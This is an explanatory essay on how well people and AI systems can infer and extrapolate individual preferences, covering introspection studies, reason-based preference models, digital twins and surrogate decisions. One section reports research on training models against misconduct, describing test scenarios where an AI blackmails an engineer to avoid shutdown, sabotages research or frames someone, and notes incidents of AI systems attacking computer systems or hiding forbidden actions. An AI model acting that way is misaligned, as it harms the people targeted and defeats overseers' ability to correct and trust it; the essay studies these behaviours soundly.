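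### False beliefs and moving weights

A preference can also rest on a false belief. Suppose Miriam has read that the vaccine often causes flu, and thinks it would raise her risk from 20% to 30%. The formula gives −30 + 20 = −10, and correctly predicts that she will refuse it. With the accurate probabilities, the vaccine is still worth +15 to her. A system that relied only on her refusal might infer that she does not mind having flu. One that modeled her beliefs separately could infer that her values were unchanged and that she needed better information. If she stays unconvinced, the dilemma is the same as with the smoker who wrongly thinks smoking does little harm.

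Both approaches also assume that part of what a person values stays fixed. In Dietrich and List's model, the properties that motivate a person can vary with the setting, but the person's ranking of combinations of properties can't. In an earlier paper, *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they call this ranking a "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons. De Font-Reaulx's formula needs stable values for the outcomes at the end of each chain. But the weight Ana gives to company may depend on whether she has just read the sign-up page or talked to her brother. If it does, there is no single weight to carry over to the service.

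*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further by leaving out stored preferences. On this theory, a person completes a pattern from their memories, social setting and sense of who they are, and a "preference" is just the most probable completion at the time. If someone used to like rock music and now likes electronic music, the theory counts this as an ordinary change, but it would be an anomaly in a model with one fixed set of preferences. The paper also argues that its theory is simpler because it can treat rational choice as one more script that people learn.

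A theory this flexible can reproduce both steady and shifting preferences, so we can't use it to predict which to expect from Ana next month unless we know a great deal about her memories and circumstances. Many preferences are also stable enough to be useful. Miriam's dislike of flu will probably stay the same when the question is reworded, even if Ana's division between company and presence does not. I would trust an extrapolation more when it depends on a weight that has stayed the same across many situations, and much less when it depends on one the person has never had to use.

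### Do people know what moved them?

If Ana's choices can't reveal her reasons, we can ask her, but her answer may be inaccurate. In choice blindness experiments, people explained choices they had not made. Nisbett and Wilson had argued much earlier, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), that people often can't report accurately on what influenced their judgements, and that even their correct reports don't come from observing their own minds.

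In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by nearly four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the average share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave a pair as the reason for their answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

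Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked about the room. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

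People can even get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the features.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people make such mistakes because they ask themselves what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only be applying a general theory about why people enjoy parties, after checking that their worst enemies weren't there. In several of the experiments, people who only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences that participants reported. On this view, reports are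 accurate when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the response.

The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they say they predicted which influences would matter no better than the participants did. They also acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that something else may often have mattered more than the influence being studied. In the word study, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of those answers would probably have come up anyway, and a student who gave the reason "my mother uses Tide" may well have been right.

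### The replies

Some critics object to how Nisbett and Wilson gathered and interpreted their evidence. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call the review of earlier research selective and argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up once we allow for participants responding to what the experimenter seemed to want. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, offer another explanation of the stocking choices. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair if it was at least as good as the last. Position would then predict their choice without being their reason for it.

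This doesn't explain why people said that their chosen pair was better. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review suggests that the experiment strongly encourages people to make something up. The pairs were identical, so any difference in quality that a person mentioned had to be wrong. The commentary compares this to testing human colour vision in dim light. People might still report their reasons well when they have some.

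*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper could then be right about comparing the stockings for quality without knowing that each pair's position on the table affected the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help a system predict what the shopper will do when someone rearranges the table.

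The strongest reply is a set of experiments on choices where people did have reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers separately estimated how much each attribute had mattered from each person's choices, and correlated these estimates with the person's own ratings.

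| | Homes, fixed set of choices | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for the person who chose | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, excluding people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for an observer who saw the choices | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. The observers in the last row saw all of one person's choices and were paid more for more accurate answers, but they still did worse than that person. This counts against the idea that people only apply general theories to themselves. It doesn't prove that people introspect, because they may remember things about themselves that an observer can't know.

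Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some had used a weighted sum, while others had taken shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful did not reliably do better. A system therefore shouldn't trust Ana's account more just because she sounds sure of it.

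The older and newer results conflict less than they first appear to. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table and told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. Size and kitchen quality are noticeable and plausible reasons for renting a home, so Nisbett and Wilson would also expect fairly accurate reports about them. The stocking and word studies involved influences that few people would think to mention. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know better which properties they care about in a given setting than which features of the setting make them care. If so, Ana could say accurately that her mother's loneliness matters to her without realising that the sign-up page had made it matter more.

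The experiments on homes also differ from Ana's situation because Morris and colleagues varied the attributes from one choice to the next, so participants could learn what they would give up for a bigger home or a better kitchen. They asked only about choices participants had already made. Ana has never chosen between more company for her mother and more time with her, so she may have no separate weights to remember. If she says she visits because her mother gets lonely, she may be reporting her reason accurately, or she may be saying what anyone would say about a daughter visiting her mother.

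A better question would separate the two, as the neighbour's offer to sit with Ana's mother did. A system could ask Ana whether she would still visit if her mother had friends round every afternoon. Her answer would be a new judgement about an imagined case, so before relying on it, the system would have to check whether she gave the same answer when the question was reworded.

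## Can AI systems learn those reasons, and does it help?

Language models have learned a lot from human writing about why people choose things. Standard preference learning makes little use of this knowledge, which is why a Bradley-Terry model can attribute a student's choice of Brown to the alphabet. Wojtowicz and colleagues try to use it through a method they call "weights to words", in which they ask a language model for reasons and then build them into the preference model.

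### From reasons to directions

Their preference model starts with 4,096 numbers for each option, which a language encoder computes from the option's text. The method replaces these with ten or fifteen named numbers.

1. The program draws 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, gives five reasons someone might have for choosing each option in a pair.
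3. The language model merges these reasons into themes and condenses the themes into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. "Privacy", for instance, runs from sharing personal experiences publicly to keeping personal matters private.
4. The language model then judges which of two options is higher on each dimension. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the program drops verdicts that change. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the remaining verdicts into scores.
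5. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number space that best predicts the scores.

The model predicts a person's choice between two options from σ(θ₁u₁ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀), where u₁ to u₁₀ are the differences between the options along these directions. It has to learn only ten weights, θ₁ to θ₁₀, for each person.

Reducing options to these dimensions removes most of the differences between them. The ten dimensions cover about 15% of the variation among the dilemmas, and a similar share among films. This is partly intended, since the model should ignore irrelevant differences such as position in the alphabet. But if someone cares about a feature that none of the dimensions captures, the model can't learn that preference. The method did worst on chatbot responses, the kind of option that RLHF usually involves. Fifteen dimensions covered 6% of the variation among them,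 about a seventh of what the best fifteen unnamed directions could cover.

Ana's record would also cause a problem in the last step. A language model could suggest both "company for her mother" and "time with her mother" as reasons. But if every option in the collection scores the same on both, the regression gives them the same direction, and the model still can't distinguish them. The developer would have to add options that score differently on the two, such as the neighbour's offer to sit with Ana's mother. These options could be hypothetical, because the language model only needs descriptions to score.

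### Letting people correct the model

Names also let people see what the model has inferred about them. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about the dimensions on which the two options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could confirm or remove each statement. Another group could change each statement's strength on a five-level scale, which ran from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films.

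The program turns these responses into a target θ̄ₖ for each weight, and then finds the weights that minimise

−Σ log σ(score of chosen option − score of rejected option) + (λ/2) Σ θₖ² + (μ/2) Σ (θₖ − θ̄ₖ)².

The first part rewards weights that fit the choices. The second pulls every weight towards 0, and the third pulls each weight towards its target. The constants λ and μ set the strength of these two pulls.

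Suppose a developer uses this formula for Ana and has options that separate company from time together. Her long record fixes the sum of the two weights at 2 but doesn't show how to split it. Without corrections, the λ term makes the split even, because 1² + 1² is the smallest sum of squares for two numbers that add up to 2. The voice service then scores 7 and a visit scores 4, although nothing Ana has done supports an even split.

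Suppose Ana removes the statement that she values company for its own sake, and her targets become 0 for company and 2 for time together. The weight on company becomes λ/(λ + μ). If μ equals λ, that weight is 1/2 and the service scores 3.5, just below a visit. If μ is ten times λ, the service scores about 0.6. Even a weak correction can reverse the prediction because her choices don't determine how the weight is split between company and time together. The same correction would barely change a weight that her choices had determined.

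### Two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 450 people said which of two actions in a moral dilemma was "more ethical or understandable". In the second, 449 people said which of two films they would rather watch right then. Each person made 20 choices and was randomly assigned to one of three groups of about 150. One group only made choices, while the other two could also correct the model by confirming and removing statements or by choosing levels.

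To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model to 19 of a person's 20 choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for each choice. In the choice-only group, they compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. In the other two groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without corrections. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The tuned columns use values of λ and μ that the researchers chose afterwards using other participants' data. The live columns use the values from the experiment itself.

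| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding corrections by confirming or removing | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding corrections by choosing a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Named dimensions gave large gains over random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the ten directions along which the options vary most, without naming them. These directions predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions, and dilemma choices somewhat less well. So on films, at least, the names did not make the predictions more accurate, though people could not have corrected the model without them.

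The gains from corrections depend heavily on tuning. With the live settings, only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. The tuned figures are fair estimates because the researchers always chose settings using data from different people than the ones they tested. To get similar gains, a developer would need data from other people in the same domain, and Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people for each new domain. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more.

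Twenty choices are also not much to learn from. Simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, with fixed weights on the named dimensions and some random noise. Accuracy using those dimensions was still only 56% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Better liked without being more accurate

Participants also compared the two models' summaries of their preferences and rated each model's prediction for a new pair of options. They preferred the corrected summaries in both experiments and with both kinds of correction, and they rated the corrected model's predictions higher. The preference for corrected summaries was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas.

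Film participants who could confirm or remove statements clearly preferred the corrected summaries, by an average of 1.07 on a signed six-point scale, but their corrections did not improve accuracy (the tuned change was −0.7 points and the live change +0.1). They may have liked the summaries because they repeated what participants had just told the program. Or the summaries may have described their taste in films well, but what they wanted to watch at that moment depended on other things. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who measured only approval would have concluded that this kind of correction made the model better at predicting people.

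For all of these predictions, the model learned from some choices between films and predicted others, using dimensions derived from the same 100 films. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not study whether the dimensions transfer to another domain. Someone who has chosen films for years would hardly find a held-out pair novel, even though the pair is new to the model. In a test closer to Ana's problem, a model would learn someone's weights from familiar ways of helping a relative and then predict that person's judgement of a service unlike any of those.

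### Inferring motives from everyday behaviour

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers people's motives from ordinary computer use rather than from choices between two options, which make up little of what people do. A program takes screenshots over several days, and a language model turns them into factual observations. Another model groups each day's observations and proposes a motive behind each group. It then groups the daily conclusions in the same way to find motives that recur across days.

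One observation can belong to several groups, because its meaning depends on the other observations in the group. Suppose someone spends the morning on administrative tasks. This suggests a habit of overcommitting if they also offered to take on more work for the lab, but procrastination if they have a pile of more important tasks unfinished. Combining observations can therefore reduce the ambiguity of each one, although the model still relies on its own assumptions about what usually motivates people.

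In the first study, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3, giving 174 ratings in total. Some statements came from the new method and others from an existing program that mostly reports facts and habits. One factual statement was that a participant used a timer website during work sessions. A statement from the new method was that the same person's use of productivity tools showed an intention to work, but that they often turned to these tools only after tasks had piled up.

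Participants agreed more strongly that the new method's statements revealed who they were and not just what they did (an average of 1.17 against −0.37). The new statements scored slightly lower on accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but nine participants are too few to show that the method is equally accurate.

In the second study, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the inferred motives were useful. They inferred motives from three days of screenshots for each of 12 other people and took tasks from the last day. An agent called Dawn proposed actions based on the motives, and a comparison agent proposed actions based on facts about the task. Participants rated 70 actions from each agent on a scale from 1 to 7.

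| Rating | Using motives | Using facts about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Meets underlying needs | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| Immediately useful | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Novel | 3.59 | 3.16 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. It suggests that knowing someone's motives can help an agent propose something they need without making the proposal less useful in the short term. Carrying out the proposals was harder. Agents completed 72% of those the researchers had them execute, and participants were lukewarm about the results.

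Some inferences were wrong in ways that would matter to an agent acting on them. One participant often cooked with friends, and the program concluded that this was harming his research. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but he didn't think the cooking was a problem. Another participant recorded her screen during spring break, and several of the program's inferences about her did not fit the rest of her life. A system that watched Ana during a month when her mother was in hospital could make the same mistake.

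The ratings also don't show whether the program found the true motives. One participant thought a therapist would need several meetings to reach the same conclusion, but people can be too easily impressed by descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students the same personality sketch, letting each believe it was individual. On average, they rated it as highly accurate. The statements in *Behavior Latticing* are more specific than Forer's, and some participants rejected theirs, so this effect probably doesn't explain all of the result. Having participants also rate statements about other participants would show how much it does explain. Predicting what people do next would be a stronger test, because an inferred motive is useful for extrapolation only if it predicts new choices correctly.

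### Teaching a model reasons for its own conduct

Developers face a similar problem when they train an AI system to behave well. They can show it only some of the situations it will meet, and hope that it acts well in the rest. The system is learning the developer's idea of good conduct rather than one user's preferences, but we can still ask whether learning the reasons behind the examples helps.

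In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used fictional tests in which an AI system has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the system can blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down, because it has learned that he is having an affair. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

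The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in similar situations that did not take the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these examples also behaved well, and was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. The best version of this training reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

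Training on conversations that looked much less like the tests produced a similar improvement. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or part of one) of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on situations like the tests could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the results of separate audits, which is dangerous because the tests would then miss a problem that is still there.

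This comparison supports the value of reasons, but it does not isolate their effect. Claude rewrote each response of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. The rewriting could have improved the explanations, the advice itself, or both. "Reasons" here means the explanations that users see, and the experiments don't show that the model privately reasons in the same way.

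Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters also helped. In one experiment, using both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Stories can describe why a character acts as well as what it does. But Kutasov and colleagues also got a small improvement by adding descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety training and using more varied instructions. These changes added no reasons, so variety must be part of the explanation.

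Work at OpenAI also suggests that training on well-chosen cases can improve a model's conduct more widely. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

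### How far the training carries

Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also describes recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

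This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues mostly compared training methods on older models and found that some generalised better than others. Lindsey is describing how well training generalises in practice, and a method can generalise better than the alternatives but still fail too often. *Teaching Claude Why* also contains signs of such failures. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the story gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so they had learned a good deal about how Claude should behave without fully applying it to themselves.

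Success in shaping a model's conduct also wouldn't show that the model could predict Ana's preferences. Anthropic wrote the constitution, so its researchers knew which reasons they wanted Claude to learn. In Ana's case, the system has to find out her reasons, which may differ from those of another daughter who visits just as often. A model that had fully learned the constitution would presumably refuse to deceive Ana's mother about who was calling, but it could still be wrong about whether Ana wanted an honest version of the service.

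## How accurately can AI predict one person's judgement on something new?

A company could also ignore Ana's reasons, give a language model all its data on her, and ask the model what she would say about the voice service. A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed data about one person and answers as that person would. Researchers have built digital twins of several thousand people and tested them mostly on survey questions, where they can compare each prediction with the person's actual answer.

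### Building and scoring a twin

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story, work, money, politics and what they valued most. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

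To make this kind of twin, the researchers put the person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt, tell the model to imitate the person, and ask it the survey questions. The model needs no special training. They can also include the person's survey answers, except the one the twin is meant to predict. The twin's accuracy is the share of questions on which it picks the same option as the person.

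However, people do not always repeat their own answers. On the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues now use for scoring, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Expecting a twin to do better seems unfair, so the researchers also divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. In the first version of the study, this gave 85%, a figure later researchers often quote.

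### What the 85% leaves out

Much of that 85% could be reached without knowing anything about the person, because many survey questions have a popular answer. Someone who ignored the interviews and predicted the most common answer for everybody would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of 79.5%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a twin closes.

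| Prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only (Claude Opus 5.5) | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview (GPT-4o) | 65.6% | 83% | 31% |
| Twin with interview (Claude Opus 5.5) | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and surveys (Claude Opus 5.5) | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
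| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Interview twins using GPT-4o, the model from the original study, score 83% on the popular measure but cover less than a third of the distance.

An AI twin can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone has a settled view on every yes/no question but accidentally gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If asked the same question twice, they would give the same answer 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A twin that always gave their settled view would match 90% of their answers. Dividing its accuracy by the person's consistency gives a score of 110%, so a twin that scored 100% could still improve.

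Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). AI "twins" of the respondents predicted their answers with 88% of the accuracy people achieved by answering the same questions again. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed the evaluation and got 89.0% for the twins, but 92.6% for simply predicting the average answer for everyone.

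### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a particular article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm in hiring. Each person's AI twin had their earlier answers to questions, including ones about their personality, reasoning and economic choices.

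Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers. It is high when people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

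| What the model knows about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random answers score 0.629. Giving a twin the full record instead of 14 demographic facts raised its accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce. The full record did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. At that level, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question (0.197 squared is about 0.04).

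Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without becoming more accurate. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. A twin that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins with full records might predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order.

A correlation's size also depends on what it compares. Park and colleagues' interview twins predicted people's personality scores with a correlation of 0.83 across the five traits within each person. A twin can do well on this measure mostly by knowing which traits people in general score highly on. The correlation was 0.56 when comparing different people on the same trait.

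*Science Advances* has since published Peng and colleagues' study. According to the news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins performed more like generic personas than like the people they were modelled on. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

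Twins also rated algorithmic hiring as more acceptable than their human counterparts did, and targeted advertising as less intrusive. A twin of Ana might therefore approve of the voice service because of the underlying model's bias toward technology, regardless of Ana's own view.

### Four parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues explain the weak correlations by splitting each answer into parts. Suppose a survey asks people how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to let a copy of their voice call a relative, and Ana answers 23. The numbers in the second column are invented. The last two columns give results from Twin-2K-500, in which 2,057 people answered questions from a set of 49, then answered them again, typically about four weeks later.

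| Part of the answer | Ana | Share of the variation around the item mean | How much of it the twins recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean: the average person's answer to this question | 40 | – | – |
| General tendency: how far Ana is above or below average across questions | +5 | 6.4% | About a third |
| Response to this item: her remaining stable difference on this question | −25 | 54.8% | About a tenth |
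| Noise: what changes when she answers again | +3 | 38.8% | None, since nobody can predict it |

The general tendency and the response to the item add up to 61.2%, so most of what sets one person's answer apart from the average was stable over those weeks. That stable part may have started as a constructed preference, but by then a twin could in principle predict it.

Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's differences from the average answer the twins predicted. They subtracted the item mean from both the person's answer and the twin's, then squared the correlation between the results. This gave 5.28% in Twin-2K-500, or about 9% of the possible 61.2%, and 4.44% in Peng and colleagues' studies. That small signal is real, because it fell to almost nothing when the researchers swapped predictions between participants.

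Ahn and colleagues also tested predictions for an American election survey and a large collection of social science experiments. Judged by ordinary accuracy, predicting that everyone would give the average answer to each question beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. But calculating that average requires other people's answers to the same question, which may not exist for something new, such as a copied voice.

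A language model can at least estimate that average. On 133 items from Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers. This would help the company guess which version of the service would be most popular. It would be little help in predicting Ana's judgement, because she differs from most customers, as the table shows.

More information about the person helped somewhat. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the squared correlation was 0.10% when the model had no information about the person, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to the same records, and it reached 9.00%. The records therefore contained predictive information that the twins didn't use. But the statistical model learned which parts of a record mattered from other people's answers to the same question,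 and those answers wouldn't exist for a new option.

The best predictor was the person's own earlier answer, which recovered 58% of the stable response to the item. No earlier answer exists for an option the person has never judged.

### Where twins do better

Twins did much better on policy questions. On the ten items in Twin-2K-500 that ask whether the person supports a particular policy, each person's stable response to the item made up 55.7% of the variation around the mean, and the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of that, or about a quarter. On 29 items outside the policy task, stable responses made up 49.7%, and the twins recovered 0.4 points, or less than a hundredth. People had plenty of stable, individual views on both sets of questions, but the twins' records included party and political ideology, which probably help a lot in predicting someone's view of a policy and very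 little in predicting most other things.

Models can also pick up political views that cut across party lines. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six fine-tuned language models, all old by now, tended to predict unseen choices more accurately than a rule that each person always prefers the policies of the candidate on their side.

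Political views aren't always easy to predict. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, and also on questions where people might want to look good. This may be compatible with the earlier finding because the questions differ. Peng and colleagues' political questions included what participants thought of people who donate to both parties, and knowing which party Ana votes for helps less in predicting that than in predicting her view of a tax.

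Park and colleagues' newer results are the most encouraging. Their twins, built from interviews and surveys, predicted people's answers with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. The twins' answers also matched those of the people they represented more often (73% of the time) than they matched those of the same model given no personal information (64%), whereas Peng and colleagues had found that their twins matched the generic model more often.

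A better model explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Adding the interview and surveys to basic demographics raised accuracy by 12.1 points when Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, and by 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model was about four points more accurate with or without the extra information, so it predicted better in general, but the information about the person helped it only slightly more. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o also had notes written from the perspective of experts such as psychologists.

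The more likely explanation is that the interviews were more closely related to the survey questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers had already removed survey questions that closely repeated the interview, but a long conversation about someone's life still covers many of the topics in a general social survey.

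Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found something similar with a long-running German household survey. They built twins of 500 participants from their past answers and tested them on 183 other survey questions. The model Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy (78.8%), and Qwen 3 had the highest average correlation (0.590). That correlation is about three times the one in Peng and colleagues' studies, where the new questions were much less related to the record.

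Newer models have not yet closed that gap. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1 at its best setting. Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent model in any of these studies, still did poorly on the economic games, even when it had two-hour interviews about people's lives to work from. When Park and colleagues compared people within each game, the choices of its interview twins had an average correlation of 0.11 with those of the people they modelled, while people's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44. In the trust game, where a player can send money to a stranger who may return some of it, participants sent 68% of their money on average and the interview twins sent 51%.

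### How new were the questions?

A question can be new to a person without being new to the model. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The model had probably read about the classic experiment, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar choice.

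Training a model on people's answers creates a similar problem, because the gains can disappear on new material. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. Given a new participant's interview and surveys, it reached 75.2%, the best result in their study. But Ahn and colleagues examined an existing model trained on 170 social science experiments, and found that it explained 7.57% of the variation around the item means in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 experiments it had not seen. An ordinary model without this training explained 1.77% in the same 40.

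Even Peng and colleagues mostly asked new questions about familiar things, such as jobs, news articles and advertisements. Results so far suggest a twin would do worse on something as unfamiliar as the voice service, although none of these studies tested this directly.

A twin's predictions are more useful when they come with reliable estimates of how likely they are to be right. Park and colleagues had the twins of 200 people give a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. This held for survey questions, but may not hold for more unusual ones. Checking whether a twin repeats its answer can't replace these probabilities. The twins gave the same answer 95% of the time when the researchers ran them again, which made them more consistent than the people they imitated, but their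 predictions were still often wrong.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Suppose Ana's mother has a severe stroke and can no longer communicate. Her doctors ask Ana whether her mother would accept a ventilator. In medical ethics, someone who decides for a patient is called a surrogate, and choosing what the patient would have chosen is called substituted judgement. Surrogates were extrapolating preferences this way long before digital twins existed, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

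David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). In these studies, patients said which treatments they would want in various imagined situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

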